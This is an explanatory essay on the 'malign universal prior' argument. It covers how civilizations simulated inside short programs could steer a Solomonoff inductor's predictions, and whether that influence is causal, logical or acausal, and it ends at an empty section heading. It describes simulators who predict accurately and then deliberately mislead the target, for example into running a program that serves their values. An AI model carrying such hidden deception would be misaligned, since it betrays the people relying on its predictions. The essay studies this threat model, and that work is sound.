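# Is the simulators' influence on a Solomonoff inductor causal, logical or acausal?

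## Solomonoff induction and the civilizations its programs contain

Solomonoff induction is an idealized method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. It considers every computer program that would have produced a given string of data, gives the shorter programs more weight, and predicts whatever the weighted programs output next. A predictor that works this way is a Solomonoff inductor. Since 2016 a small literature has discussed an odd consequence of the method. Some short programs compute entire universes, and a civilization that arises in such a universe might work out that its actions determine part of the program's output. It could then choose that output to influence whoever relies on the inductor.

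One can describe this influence as ordinary causation inside a computation, as control over a mathematical fact, or as acausal influence. In acausal influence, one party affects another because the second reasons about the first, with no causal path from the first to the second. The description matters because theories of rational choice disagree about which kinds of influence an agent should consider.

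### The universal prior

The method rests on a probability distribution over data, the universal prior, which many authors call the Solomonoff prior. Solomonoff's own presentation was not fully rigorous, and according to Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, it was Leonid Levin who supplied the proper mathematical framework around 1970. The definition starts from a universal machine U, a computer that can run any program, reads its program bit by bit, and cannot erase what it has written. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, define the prior of a string x as

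M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over every program p whose output on U begins with x,

where ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits. Each extra bit halves a program's weight. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, offers a rough way to read the formula: feed the machine random bits, and M(x) is about the chance that its output starts with x. Ten coin tosses produce a particular 10-bit program once in 1,024 tries on average. The sum includes only minimal programs, those with no bits to spare, so padding a program with idle bits does not earn it a second entry. A string can therefore have a high prior because one of its programs is short or because it has a great many programs.

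The inductor predicts by conditioning on the data. Once it has observed x, its probability that the next bit is 1 is M(x1)/M(x), where x1 is x followed by a 1. Grau-Moya and colleagues point out that this amounts to Bayesian updating over programs. Each program p starts with weight 2^(−ℓ(p)). Programs whose output disagrees with the data drop out, and the rest keep their relative weights. (The probabilities of 0 and 1 can sum to less than one because some programs stop producing output after x, and a standard rescaling corrects this.) The calculation doesn't depend on how a program produces its output or how long it takes.

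No algorithm can compute the prior exactly. An algorithm can only approach the inductor's predictions in the limit, and Sterkenburg explains that a later estimate is not guaranteed to be better than an earlier one. Grau-Moya and colleagues define a computable version that includes only programs up to a maximum length and stops each one after a set number of steps.

The prior also depends on the choice of U, since a program that is short on one machine may be long on another. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, recall the usual reassurance that changing the machine shifts the bound on wrong predictions only by a constant. When a deterministic computable process generates the data, the number of wrong predictions stays below a multiple of the length of the shortest program for that data. But the bound doesn't restrict where in the sequence the errors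 fall, so an inductor can satisfy it and still be wrong about a bit on which somebody has staked a great deal.

### A case with three programs

Suppose exactly three programs fit the data so far, with lengths of 10, 11 and 12 bits. Their weights of 2⁻¹⁰, 2⁻¹¹ and 2⁻¹² are in the ratio 4:2:1, so after conditioning their shares are 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. The 10-bit and 12-bit programs both output 0 next. The 11-bit program computes a universe with a civilization in it, and its next bit is whatever that civilization has written at the spot the program reads. The members of this civilization are called the simulators because they model the inductor's world to decide what to write. The target is the person, civilization or machine that acts on the inductor's predictions.

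If the simulators write 1, the inductor gives 1 a probability of 2/7, or about 29 per cent. If they write 0, it gives 1 no probability at all. (With infinitely many programs in the mixture the figure would be small instead of zero.)

Their choice also affects their later influence. If they write 1 and the next bit of data is 0, the 11-bit program drops out. The simulators lose their whole share on that single bit, and the other two programs hold 4/5 and 1/5. If they write 1 and the next bit is 1, the other two programs drop out and the simulators determine every prediction from then on. If they write 0 and the next bit is 0, all three shares stay the same.

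Whether 2/7 is useful to the simulators depends on the target's threshold for acting. A target who acts whenever the probability of a 1 exceeds one quarter will act only if the simulators write 1. A target who requires better than even odds will make the same choice whichever bit they write.

### The argument of Christiano and Xu

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2016 that the universal prior does contain programs like the 11-bit one. Mark Xu restated the argument and added examples in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020).

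A program that predicts our world may do so by computing another one. Xu compares this to an invented programming language, python^10, in which the programmer must type every character of a command ten times. For nearly any task, the shortest program in this language is a brief call to the ordinary Python interpreter, followed by ordinary Python code. The shortest program for a stream of data might be similarly indirect. To predict what a certain person types next, a program could simulate the person and the room, or the Earth, or the whole universe from its beginning, and then pick out the typing. It could also simulate a different universe, whose inhabitants have some reason to simulate ours, and output what they come up with. The prior doesn't penalize the computation needed to simulate a universe, because it penalizes only program length and ignores running time.

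A short program can simulate a simple universe. Xu's standard example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a fixed rule about their neighbours. Xu guesses that the rule, a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life and a procedure for reading out bits would together take about 16 bytes, and considers 10 to 1,000 bytes a reasonable range. If a universe like this runs for long enough, evolution somewhere in it produces agents with preferences, who gradually gain control of more of their surroundings.

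The inhabitants eventually discover the laws of their universe. If the laws are simple, they can infer that a short program computes their world, and therefore that their behaviour contributes to the universal prior. They have to rely on reasoning alone because the machine never reads its output back, so nothing that happens in their universe can show them what has been output or whether anyone is using it.

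The simulators next need to identify the output channel, the feature of their universe from which the program reads its bits. In the Game of Life this could be one cell, sampled at regular intervals, or the parity of the number of live cells. Xu gives the example of a program that simulates our own universe and, every hour from the year 2100 onwards, outputs 1 if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and 0 if there is not. Humanity could decide what this program outputs by moving iron. Xu notes that the program is so complicated that it carries very little weight, and the example only shows the mechanism. Simulators who wanted real influence would work on the channels that take the fewest bits to specify, among those they could control. For instance, sampling a cell that was alive at the start is simpler than sampling one elsewhere, and reporting its state is simpler than reporting the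 reverse. The simulators can write to many channels at once, so they do not have to settle on a single guess.

Simulators cannot use some simple channels, because a program that samples a cell from the first moment will output a long run of bits before anyone exists to influence them. Xu answers that specifying a late starting time need not take many bits, since very large numbers can have very short descriptions. Xu also relays Christiano's point that a program that predicts one person's typing by simulating our universe must also specify where and when to start reading, so the simulators' channels are not the only ones that require these extra bits.

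Once the simulators have a channel, they must first use it to output exactly what the target will observe, because a single mismatch with the data would eliminate their program. To predict those observations, they model other universes and look for places where someone uses a Solomonoff inductor to make a decision. They can ignore lifeless universes, where accurate predictions gain them nothing, and Xu suggests that they would favour inductors whose universal machine happens to give the simulators' own universe a short description. This modelling could take enormous computing power, which a civilization could use for other things, and Xu allows that this might deter them. But the computing power needed is more or less fixed, while the number of universes they could influence may be large.

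The simulators predict accurately until a decision comes up that they care about. Then they stop predicting accurately and output whatever will lead the target to act as they prefer. In Xu's admittedly contrived example, the target asks the inductor what program to write and run next. The simulators could answer with a program that shares their values, or one that brings them into existence in the target's world.

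Xu argues that a program which predicts correctly for a while and then misleads needs no extra bits to specify the switch. The program specifies some physics, a starting state and a channel, and the simulators themselves devise the plan to predict first and deviate later. In the toy case, the program has 11 bits whichever bit the simulators write. This answers the objection that such a program must be longer, and so weigh less, than one that keeps predicting correctly. It leaves open how short such programs are compared with programs that keep predicting correctly. That affects how much influence the simulators have, but we can ask what kind of influence it is without settling the amount.

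### Newcomb's problem and four decision theories

The simulators' plan makes sense only if the target's behaviour counts as something their choice can affect. Decision theorists have disagreed about what a choice can affect since 1969, when Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb had devised (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Causal Decision Theory*). *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes an agent who faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor who has been right 99 per cent of the time has already filled the boxes, and put the million in the opaque box only if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box.

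An agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) chooses the act with the best expected causal effects. The agent can't now change what is in the opaque box, and whatever it contains, the two boxes together hold $1,000 more than the opaque one alone, so a CDT agent takes both.

Under evidential decision theory (EDT), she should choose the act she would be most pleased to learn she had chosen. Taking one box is evidence that the million is there, so that act is worth $990,000 in expectation, against $11,000 for taking both. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) shows that an agent following EDT takes one box if the probability of a two-boxing prediction is higher for those who take both boxes than for those who take one, by more than the ratio of the smaller prize to the larger. That ratio is 1 to 1,000 here, so a predictor who is equally reliable about both kinds of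 agent needs to be right only slightly more than 50.05 per cent of the time.

Yudkowsky and Soares introduced functional decision theory (FDT), under which an agent chooses as if she were setting the output of her decision procedure wherever that procedure runs. Its formula uses the output of a mathematical function where CDT's uses a physical act. The predictor's model of the agent computes the same function as the agent herself, so if the function outputs "one box", the model will almost certainly have given that answer too, and the million is there. FDT and EDT both recommend taking one box, but FDT's reason is the shared computation, while EDT requires only a correlation.

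Updateless decision theory (UDT) grew out of a proposal in Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). It tells an agent to follow the policy that looked best before she learned her own situation, where a policy assigns an action to every possible observation. Before learning her situation, she would expect to make more money with a policy of taking one box, so UDT recommends taking one box. *Updateless Decision Theory*, an entry in the LessWrong forum's wiki, explains that CDT and EDT instead judge each act by the beliefs the agent holds when she acts.

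### Three links between the simulators and the target

The simulators resemble both the predictor and the agent in Newcomb's problem. They are like the predictor because they model the target, and like the agent because the target's inductor relies on a program that contains their choice. This arrangement has three links, which run from the simulators' choice to their program's output, from that output to the inductor's prediction, and from the target's behaviour back to the simulators' reasons for choosing.

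Within the simulators' universe, the link from choice to output looks causal, since they set a cell and the program reads it. From outside, the 11-bit program is a fixed string on a fixed machine, so its next bit is a mathematical fact, like the thousandth digit of pi. The toy case considers both the simulators writing 1 and their writing 0, but only one of these can be true of that program. Dai proposes a way to speak of choice even so. An agent should regard itself as a program S and its decision as the output that S returns on a given input. Any larger program that calls S as a subroutine uses this output, so the agent can trace the consequences of returning one output instead of another. The simulators' universe is such a program, and it contains their decision procedure.

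The inductor gets from a program's output to a prediction by arithmetic alone. Under the formula for M, the probability that the next bit is 1 is 2/7 if the 11-bit program outputs a 1, and zero if it outputs a 0. The inductor must first obtain that output, either by running the program or by reasoning about it.

The link from the target back to the simulators is different because the target sends them no signal. The simulators write 1 because they expect a target who sees 2/7 to do something they want, and that expectation comes entirely from a model they built inside their own universe. Without this link, simulators who wrote 1 on a whim would still raise the probability to 2/7, but they would have no view about the target and could hardly be trying to influence it.

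Those who call the influence causal are thinking of a physical inductor that runs the program. The simulators set the cell, the program outputs the bit, the inductor makes its prediction, and the target acts, in that order. Those who call it logical focus on the link from choice to output, where the simulators' decision settles a mathematical fact that is the same for every inductor that weighs their program. Those who call it acausal focus on the simulators' reason to act, which comes from the target's behaviour even though nothing passes from the target to them.

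## The view that the influence is ordinary causation

Suppose the inductor is a physical machine in the target's office that makes its predictions by running the programs in its mixture. No machine can do this for the full universal prior, but one could do it for the three programs of the toy case, or for a computable version of the prior. While the machine runs the 11-bit program, each cell of the simulators' universe is a bit in its memory, and each bit is a voltage on a chip. The simulators, their instruments and their arguments about what to write are all patterns in those voltages. When the simulators settle on 1, the machine enters a different state than it would have if they had settled on 0, and this affects its later states, including the 2/7 that the target reads on the screen.

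All of this happens in one building over one stretch of time. People readily say that a chess program lost because it undervalued a pawn, and those who take the causal view regard the simulators' choice as the same kind of event.

The view depends on what it is for a machine to run a program. In *Structuralism and the Limits of Skepticism*, David Chalmers argues that running a program is itself a causal condition. A machine runs a program only if its physical states map to the program's formal states in such a way that, whenever the program's rules take one formal state to another, being in a physical state that maps to the first causes the machine to enter one that maps to the second. Chalmers is answering Hilary Putnam and John Searle, who argued that one can read any computation into any physical system, so that under some interpretation a wall runs a word processor. If they were right,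 we could infer nothing about causes from the fact that a machine runs the simulators.

This condition also covers transitions that the program never goes through. A machine that only played back a recording of the simulators' history would fail it, because altering one frame of a recording does not change the next frame. In a machine that meets the condition, states in which the simulators decide on 1 put a 1 in the cell, and states in which they decide on 0 would have put a 0 there.

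### The interventionist test

We can check this claim with the interventionist account of causation that James Woodward and Judea Pearl developed. On this account, X is a cause of Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or the probability of Y, while other relevant factors stay the same. An intervention sets X directly, overrides whatever normally determines X, and affects Y only through X. Pearl describes a system with one equation for each variable. An intervention on a variable replaces its equation with a constant and leaves the other equations unchanged.

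In the toy case, let D be the simulators' decision, C the sampled cell, O the program's output, P the probability of a 1 that the machine displays, and A the target's act. For a target who acts whenever the probability exceeds one quarter, the equations are

C = D

O = C

P = (2/7) × O

A = 1 if P > 1/4, and otherwise 0.

The weights stay fixed, and so do the outputs of the other two programs, which are both 0. If we set D to 1, P is 2/7 and the target acts. If we set D to 0, P is 0 and the target does nothing. By this test the simulators' decision causes both the prediction and the act.

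If we set D to 1 but hold the cell at 0, P stays at 0, so the decision affects the prediction through the cell. If a technician changes the figure on the screen, D stays the same, so the prediction doesn't cause the decision. If the target requires better than even odds, switching D still moves P between 0 and 2/7 but never changes A, so in that case the simulators cause the prediction but not the act.

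A technician could carry out the test on the actual machine by pausing the run just before the simulators write, changing the voltages that make up their decision, and letting the run continue. Flipping the cell itself would be easier but would show only that the cell affects the prediction.

A variable in a causal model of a computer can stand for a pattern spread over many components, so D can belong in the equations even though no single transistor stores the simulators' decision. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) defends this way of describing computers. It treats computational explanation as a kind of causal explanation, in which a computational model identifies what makes a difference to what and can describe a system at different levels of abstraction. Running the model forward gives the system's actual behaviour, and setting one variable before running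 it shows what would have happened otherwise.

When the system is a computer, the test's intervention can make its output wrong. Suppose the simulators in fact write 1, and the technician changes their decision to 0. The machine now displays 0, but the correct value under the formula for M is still 2/7, because the 11-bit program outputs a 1 when nobody interferes with it. Interventionists can accept this error, since every intervention changes a system from outside, and the target acts on whatever the screen shows. But the test supports a causal claim only about events in a particular machine, not about the value of M.

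### A civilization that suspects someone is computing it

Christiano came to think his 2016 argument was unclear, and in 2021 he retold it as a story about our own civilization. Over an immensely long history, we spread through the universe and complete our physics. We discover that a very small Turing machine (an abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on tapes) generates all of it; Christiano imagines one with 22 internal states. We have also simulated enormous numbers of other civilizations and found that perhaps one in a million uses Turing machines as its model of computation. In the story, Turing machines are foreign to us and do not seem especially profound, so it is suspicious that our physics has such a short description in this formalism. Our universe looks like the kind that turns up when somebody defines a universal prior, and we begin to take seriously the possibility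 that we exist in the imagination of someone thinking about Solomonoff induction.

We then devote a tiny part of our resources to the possibility. As in Xu's account, we study the inductors that give our universe a high weight and look for output channels we can control. Some of these channels start very late, and others start only under a condition that never arises naturally. We write our chosen sequence wherever doing so takes few resources: in collisions at unprecedented energies, in structures large enough for some output rule to detect, or in the value of a field at a distinctive spot. We continue even though we never learn whether any of it works.

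Christiano also explains why the project need not take many resources. A civilization could pursue it with a probability of 1 per cent and otherwise use its resources for other things, which would reduce its weight in the prior by only about 7 bits. Such a loss may matter little. In his example, programs like ours have 1,000 times the weight of the program that describes the target's data honestly, so they hold 99.9 per cent of the total, and if their weight is halved they still hold 99.8 per cent.

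The civilization chooses a channel by considering the effects of its actions, as an engineer does when choosing between transmitters. It ignores the channels it can't control because nothing it did would change their output, and it compares the others by how much influence they offer for the resources they require.

The lack of feedback doesn't change this. Suppose a sailor on a sinking ship throws a message in a bottle overboard, and years later a stranger finds it and delivers it to the sailor's family. The sailor never learns of the delivery but caused it, since there would have been nothing to deliver if the bottle had stayed on board. Likewise, someone outside a black hole can send a flash of light to a traveller who has already fallen in, though physics rules out any reply. Feedback gives an agent evidence of an effect, but the effect can occur without feedback. The simulators should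 be less confident than the sailor that their message will arrive, because they have only a theory about where their universe comes from, while the sailor has seen things float and knows that people walk on beaches.

### Simulators and transistors

A critic might accept that the machine's states cause the prediction but deny that the simulators cause anything. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim argued that if every physical event has a sufficient physical cause, then a mental state distinct from its physical basis causes no physical events, unless such events regularly have two sufficient causes at once. In the inductor, the voltages at one moment are sufficient for the voltages at the next, and eventually for the 2/7 on the screen. The simulators' decision then seems either to be identical to those voltages or to have no effect. Kim's reasoning also applies inside the simulated universe, where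 the current states of a cell and its neighbours determine the cell's next state.

Several works on computers conclude the opposite. Ellis and Drossel (2019), in *How Downwards Causation Occurs in Digital Computers*, argue that high-level programs control whether electrons flow through particular transistors at particular times. *Emergence in Solid State Physics and Biology* (2020) defends calling this causation on the ground that a different algorithm leads to different electron flows. *Recognising Top-Down Causation* (2012) gives the everyday example of a computer whose gates carry different currents depending on whether it is running a music player, a word processor or a spreadsheet.

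Kim could reply that loading a different program means storing different voltages, and that these voltages account for the whole difference. The examples also compare one program with another, whereas the simulators choose within a single program.

Stephen Yablo's idea of proportionality provides a better answer. Yablo imagines a pigeon that has learned to peck at red things and pecks at a scarlet triangle. The triangle's being scarlet was sufficient for the peck, but it is too specific to be the cause, because the pigeon would also have pecked at a crimson one. The cause is the triangle's being red. Christian List and Peter Menzies turned this into a two-part condition. A state makes the difference to an effect if the effect occurs when the state is present and would not occur if the state were absent.

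The exact voltages in the machine when the simulators decide on 1 fail the second part of the condition. If they had not occurred, the most likely alternative would have been a slightly different set, with a few electrons elsewhere, in which the simulators still decided on 1 and the screen still showed 2/7. The decision meets both parts, since the screen would have shown 0 if the simulators had decided on 0. So on this account the decision is the cause, and the voltages are how the machine happened to realize it. The 1 in the cell also makes a difference to the prediction, but this is consistent with the decision being the cause, because the 1 is a later stage of the same causal process.

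Even a critic who rejects proportionality needs a further reason to treat the simulators' decision differently from human decisions, if they think human decisions cause things. The simulators' decision is related to voltages much as a human decision is related to neurons, so if Kim's argument rules out their decision as a cause, it rules out ours too.

One might doubt that the simulators can cause anything because they are only virtual. Fraser (2024), in *The Social Reality of Virtual Worlds*, sets out and criticizes an argument by Chalmers against this. Chalmers argues that virtual objects have causal powers, since they affect users and one another. Only digital objects, the data structures in the computer, really have those powers, so virtual objects must be digital objects. A data structure has a location, though often a scattered one, and changing its values predictably changes what the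 computer does. Different pieces of hardware may hold the same structure at different times, much as a wave passes through different water. On this view, the simulators are data structures in the inductor, with whatever causal powers those structures have.

Fraser objects that we sort virtual objects by what we expect to see. In the game *Super Mario Bros*, a small figure touches a mushroom and a taller figure replaces it. Players count the two as one character who has grown, even if the computer has replaced one data structure with another. In an online game, network delay can leave a character dead on one player's machine and alive on another's, so one virtual object has incompatible properties. These are good reasons to doubt that a game character is simply a data structure. They are much weaker when applied to the simulators, who have no players to sort them and whose world runs by its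 own rules whether or not anyone is watching. In any case, the causal view requires only data structures with causal powers, and Fraser accepts those.

A more radical denial comes from integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to a system's intrinsic causal power. *Consciousness* (2014), which defends the theory, argues that a simulated brain is not conscious, just as a simulated star doesn't bend space-time around the computer. But it also accepts that the physical computer running the simulation is as real as a brain. The simulators need only affect which bit the computer produces, and a simulated star can do that if a program reports its brightness.

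If the theory is correct, the simulators may feel nothing, and some people would then hesitate to say that they choose. Chalmers also denies that consciousness consists in playing a causal role, but he accepts that some cognitive states consist in playing one. If deciding to write 1 is one of those states, an unconscious simulator could still make that decision.

A related dispute is about whether simulated people have true beliefs. Chalmers argues in *The Simulation Hypothesis* that if we are in a simulation, the objects around us are real. He replies to the philosopher Terry Horgan, who holds that simulated beings are systematically mistaken about their world. If Horgan is right, the simulators are wrong about what they are touching when they set the cell, but the cell still changes.

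### Whether separate universes can interact

The simulators and the target seem to be in different universes, and David Lewis gave an influential argument that nothing in one possible world can cause anything in another. For Lewis, things belong to the same world exactly when they are related in space or time, so no spatial or temporal relation connects two worlds. He also analysed causation in terms of what would have happened otherwise, which we assess by looking at what happens in the worlds most like a given one. This procedure gives no sense to the claim that if an event in one world had not happened, an event in another world would not have happened either.

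But the simulators computed inside the inductor (the run instance) are not in another world by Lewis's standard. They are in the machine's memory, some distance from the target, and they exist only while the machine runs the program. If someone cuts the power, their history ends. We call what the program computes a universe because it has its own laws and inhabitants, and because distances between its cells need not match distances on the chip. A billion of its years might also take the machine an afternoon. The events still happen in the target's space and time.

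The simulators also can't look out of the machine, but Lewis's criterion concerns spatial and temporal relations, not whether either party can observe the other. The run instance and the target are parts of one world, and the equations of the toy case describe a series of events within it.

### Michael Cohen's objection

In a 2021 reply to Christiano, the researcher Michael Cohen accepts that simple programs may contain civilizations, but argues that the inhabitants can't know how their program produces its output. In a Turing machine of the kind Christiano describes, the inhabitants live on the work tapes. A separate part of the machine's instructions determines what the machine writes on the output tape, and the machine never reads that tape back.

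Cohen gives the example of a machine with two work tapes, an input tape, two symbols and ten internal states. In each of 80 situations, the machine may write a 0, a 1 or nothing, which gives 3⁸⁰ possible output rules, or about 10³⁸. Even if the inhabitants know every other detail of the machine, they can at best treat these rules as equally likely. Each rule also has a mirror image that writes 0 wherever the original writes 1. Cohen concludes that a conspicuous beacon is no more likely than anything else to affect the output in the intended way. At most, the simulators know that the output resembles some stream of data in a world that contains computers.

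The problem appears in the toy case if the simulators think their program is equally likely to copy the cell or reverse it. Whichever bit they write, they expect the probability on the screen to be 1/7 on average, halfway between 0 and 2/7, so they have no reason to prefer either bit. Yet whether the program copies the cell or reverses it, changing the bit they write changes the probability on the screen by 2/7.

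Having an effect is different from being able to steer it. A child who pulls unlabelled levers in a signal box causes trains to change tracks but cannot send a particular train to a particular town. For interventionists, causation requires that changing one thing would change another, but the agent need not know in which direction. So even if Cohen is entirely right, the simulators' choice still causes the prediction. They just can't use that influence on purpose, which removes most of what makes the scenario interesting.

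Christiano's main reply is that the simulators can influence the prediction after all, because the inductor has already compared their program with the data. Suppose the data so far is 011 and they want the next bit to be 1, so they write 0111. If the program copies, it outputs 0111. If it reverses each bit, it outputs 1000, and the inductor discards it at the first bit. Neither rule makes the program output 0110, so if the simulators guess the rule wrong, they lose their influence on that channel but never cause it to predict 0. They can therefore assume that the program copies, since otherwise their choice makes no difference to the prediction. The mirror-image rules do halve the simulators' weight, but Christiano points out that they also halve the weight of a program that faithfully reads the target's data.

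Christiano also questions whether simulators need to do well in absolute terms. An honest program must locate a particular camera on a particular planet, and very few output rules do that. As an illustration, he suggests that one rule in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ reads a given camera, while one in 2⁶⁰⁰ reads the highest-energy events in the universe, which an advanced civilization could control. A guess could then be very unlikely to succeed and still be 2⁴⁰⁰ times more likely to succeed than the honest program is to be drawn.

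Cohen conceded that the inhabitants are not wholly ignorant, since writing a certain 1,000-bit string somewhere in their world makes their output slightly more likely to contain it. Cohen still considered their control extremely limited. The discussion then turned to how many bits of improbability each step of Christiano's story requires, which Cohen roughly estimated as follows.

| Step | Estimated cost in bits |
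|---|---|
| A civilization emerges | 18 |
| The program has not yet begun its output | 18 |
| The civilization guesses a channel correctly | 40 |
| It decides to output the data that important inductors will see | 15 |
| It decides to mislead them | 5 |

These come to 96 bits. Cohen estimated that a program that picks out the same important data directly, with no civilization to mislead anyone, would take 30 bits. The estimates were very uncertain, and Cohen's range for the channel alone ran from 18 to 150 bits. Christiano answered that if one program may search through worlds for important data, another may search for patterns that civilizations have left to be found, and Cohen then lowered the 40 to 25. They still disagreed about how much weight such simulators have, but both assumed that what the simulators do can affect the output.

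The 5 bits in the last row reflect another of Cohen's arguments. An inductor no longer needs a program that has made a wrong prediction and may stop running it. Simulators who mislead the target would then end their own computed world, and Cohen thinks most civilizations that cared about their output would rather keep it accurate and survive. Christiano regards this fear as bad metaphysics. On the causal view, the fear is at least of something real, because the instance being run does end when the machine stops running it.

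### The simulators outside the machine

The causal view has no comparable answer for the base instance, the same simulators in a universe that exists independently of any inductor. These simulators have the same laws and history as the run instance, build the same models of the target, and reach the same decision. But they are nowhere in the target's space or time, so Lewis's argument applies to them in full.

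On the interventionist test, too, the base instance's decision causes nothing that the target ever sees. Suppose the simulators write 1 in both instances, and we change the decision in the base universe to 0 while holding everything in the target's world fixed. The machine still runs the 11-bit program, the run instance still writes 1, and the screen still shows 2/7.

The civilization in Christiano's story can't tell whether it is being run on a machine, because a universe with no machine behind it could follow exactly the same laws. The strength of its causal reason to write 1 therefore depends on how likely it thinks it is that it's being run. If the inductor works out the program's output without running the program, there may be no run instance.

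Even so, the base instance's decision matches the output that the machine computes, and someone who knew only the decision could use it to predict the 2/7 correctly. When two events match reliably and neither affects the other, we normally look for a common cause. For example, two newspapers might print the same misspelt name because both copied it from one agency report. The base universe and the machine's computation have no such common cause. They have the same rules and the same starting state, and it is a mathematical fact that these lead to a 1. No event in either place brought that fact about, so a description of causes alone does not explain the match.

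## The view that the influence is logical

On the logical view, the two places match because they share a computation. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the idea with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, each adding 6288 and 1048. Both display 7336, barring a fault such as a cosmic ray striking a circuit. If humans and aliens on different sides of the universe had discovered arithmetic independently, their calculators would agree just as well, even without the common history that could serve as a common cause for calculators on Earth. They would agree because both compute the same function, which has only one value for that input.

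Yudkowsky and Soares say that when two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of both subjunctively depends on that function. This is more than correlation. If a calculator in Paris and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, their colours are only correlated, because the Tokyo calculator would still be pink if the Parisians had bought a green one. Causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. If a scribe copies down what the Paris calculator displays, what the scribe writes depends on the calculator both causally and subjunctively.

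On this view, their program's next bit depends on what the simulators decide, even though they do not change it. The machine U and the 11 bits determine the next bit, just as two numbers determine their sum. Someone who adds 6288 and 1048 by hand carries a 1 out of the units column, and the 3 in the tens place depends on that carry, although neither could have been different. Likewise, someone who worked out the program's next bit step by step would reach a stage at which the simulators weigh what to write, and the bit depends on the outcome. A calculation of the thousandth digit of pi has no such stage, so nobody has logical control over that digit.

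The value of M itself therefore depends on the simulators' choice. The choice also appears in the base instance and in every run at once. Any inductor with the three programs of the toy case will assign 2/7 to a 1 if the simulators' deliberation ends in 1, wherever and whenever somebody builds it. An inductor with a different mixture will assign a different probability but use the same bit for the simulators' program. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020) points out that this kind of dependence holds regardless of the order of events, so a prediction can depend on a decision even if the prediction was made before the agent was born.

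### Deterministic twins

Yudkowsky and Soares describe an agent and her psychological twin, who sit in separate rooms and must each cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000, and if both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. A CDT agent reasons that defecting earns her an extra $1,000 whatever her twin does. Her twin reasons the same way, so both defect and each gets $1,000.

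Human twins might differ in some small respect, so suppose the two are copies of one deterministic program and receive exactly the same inputs. Unless the hardware fails, they can't make different choices. If one copy picks a tune to hum, the other hums it too, even if their rooms are so far apart that light couldn't cross between them in time. Neither copy sends the other anything, and their choices match because each works out what the same program does with the same input.

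The base simulators and the run instance are copies in this strict sense, which matters because many objections to FDT concern agents who are merely similar. MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, points out that a predictor in Newcomb's problem might know only that Scots tend to take one box and the English two. Such a predictor runs nothing like the agent's algorithm, so FDT seems to treat the prediction as a correlation and recommend taking both boxes. A blog post, *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), argues that FDT gives no verdict unless the predictor runs an exact simulation, because there is no fact about what one algorithm would have output if a different one had behaved differently.

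An inductor that runs the 11-bit program meets even this demand, because it runs the simulators' own program rather than an approximation of them. It also meets a condition in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* that the other party's action be at least minimally sensitive to the agent's choice. An agent who plays against a rock with "cooperate" written on it should defect, because the rock's move is the same whatever she does. The inductor's prediction, however, moves between 0 and 2/7 with the simulators' choice. The exact match covers only the link from that choice to the output, and the simulators' model of the target may still be rough.

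### One node with two arrows

FDT represents this situation with a graph. The top node, F, stands for what the simulators' decision procedure returns. One arrow runs from F to B, the bit that the base simulators write in their own universe, and another runs from F to O, the program's output, but no arrow connects B and O. From O, the path follows the causal equations through the probability P to the target's act A. Arrows from A and B end at V, the value of the outcome to the simulators, who care about what the target does and what they give up by writing the bit.

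In the notation of this graph, Levinstein and Soares's formula for the expected utility of an output a is

U(a) = Σ P(s | do(F = a)) × u(a, s), summed over every state s of the world,

where u(a, s) is the value of the outcome that a and s produce together. (Inside the formula, P is the agent's probability function.) The expression do(F = a) stands for an intervention that sets F to a. She then chooses the output with the highest total. CDT's formula for the base simulators has do(B = a) instead, and *Cheating Death in Damascus* sums up the difference in a slogan: "Intervene on your algorithm, not on your action."

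In the toy case, setting F to 1 makes both B and O equal 1 and raises the probability to 2/7, which is enough for a target with a threshold of one quarter to act. Setting B to 1 changes only the cell in the base universe. So FDT recommends writing 1 if the simulators value the target's act more than what they give up by writing it.

In the full theory, F stands for the output of FDT given the agent's own probabilities and her own graph, so the graph contains a node that refers to the graph. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this harmless. A theorem by Stephen Kleene shows how to construct data that contain an accurate description of themselves, and the agent needs only a name for the output, not its value. When she observes something new, she intervenes instead on the node for her procedure's output given that observation.

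The graph also excludes correlations that do not reflect dependence. All three programs in the toy case have agreed on every bit so far. If the simulators write 0, their bit will match the 10-bit program's output again. But that output does not depend on F, so it would be 0 even if the simulators wrote 1.

Levinstein and Soares illustrate the same point with a blackmail letter. An agent has heard a rumour that termites have done $1,000,000 of damage to her house. An honest and accurate predictor, who knows whether the rumour is true, sends her a letter only if either the house is sound and she will pay $1,000 on reading the letter, or the house has termites and she will not pay. Among people who receive the letter, those who pay have sound houses, so an EDT agent pays. An FDT agent refuses, because whether the house has termites does not depend on her decision procedure.

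Levinstein and Soares use a case from the philosopher Arif Ahmed to argue that a link without causation can matter to a decision. Death has predicted whether you will be in Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow and will go to that city. You value your life at $1,000 and can travel for free. For $1 you can buy a truly random coin, which Death cannot predict, and let it choose the city. Without the coin you will certainly die, and with it you have an even chance of surviving, worth $499 after you pay for the coin. If you follow CDT, you treat Death's location as independent of your choice. If you think Death is in Damascus with probability q, you value being there at 1,000(1 − q) dollars and being in Aleppo at 1,000q. One of these is always at least $500, so you don't buy the coin. Levinstein and Soares allow that some other version of CDT might recommend buying it, but the versions they examine go wrong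 because they ignore a dependence that you know exists.

### Supposing a mathematical falsehood

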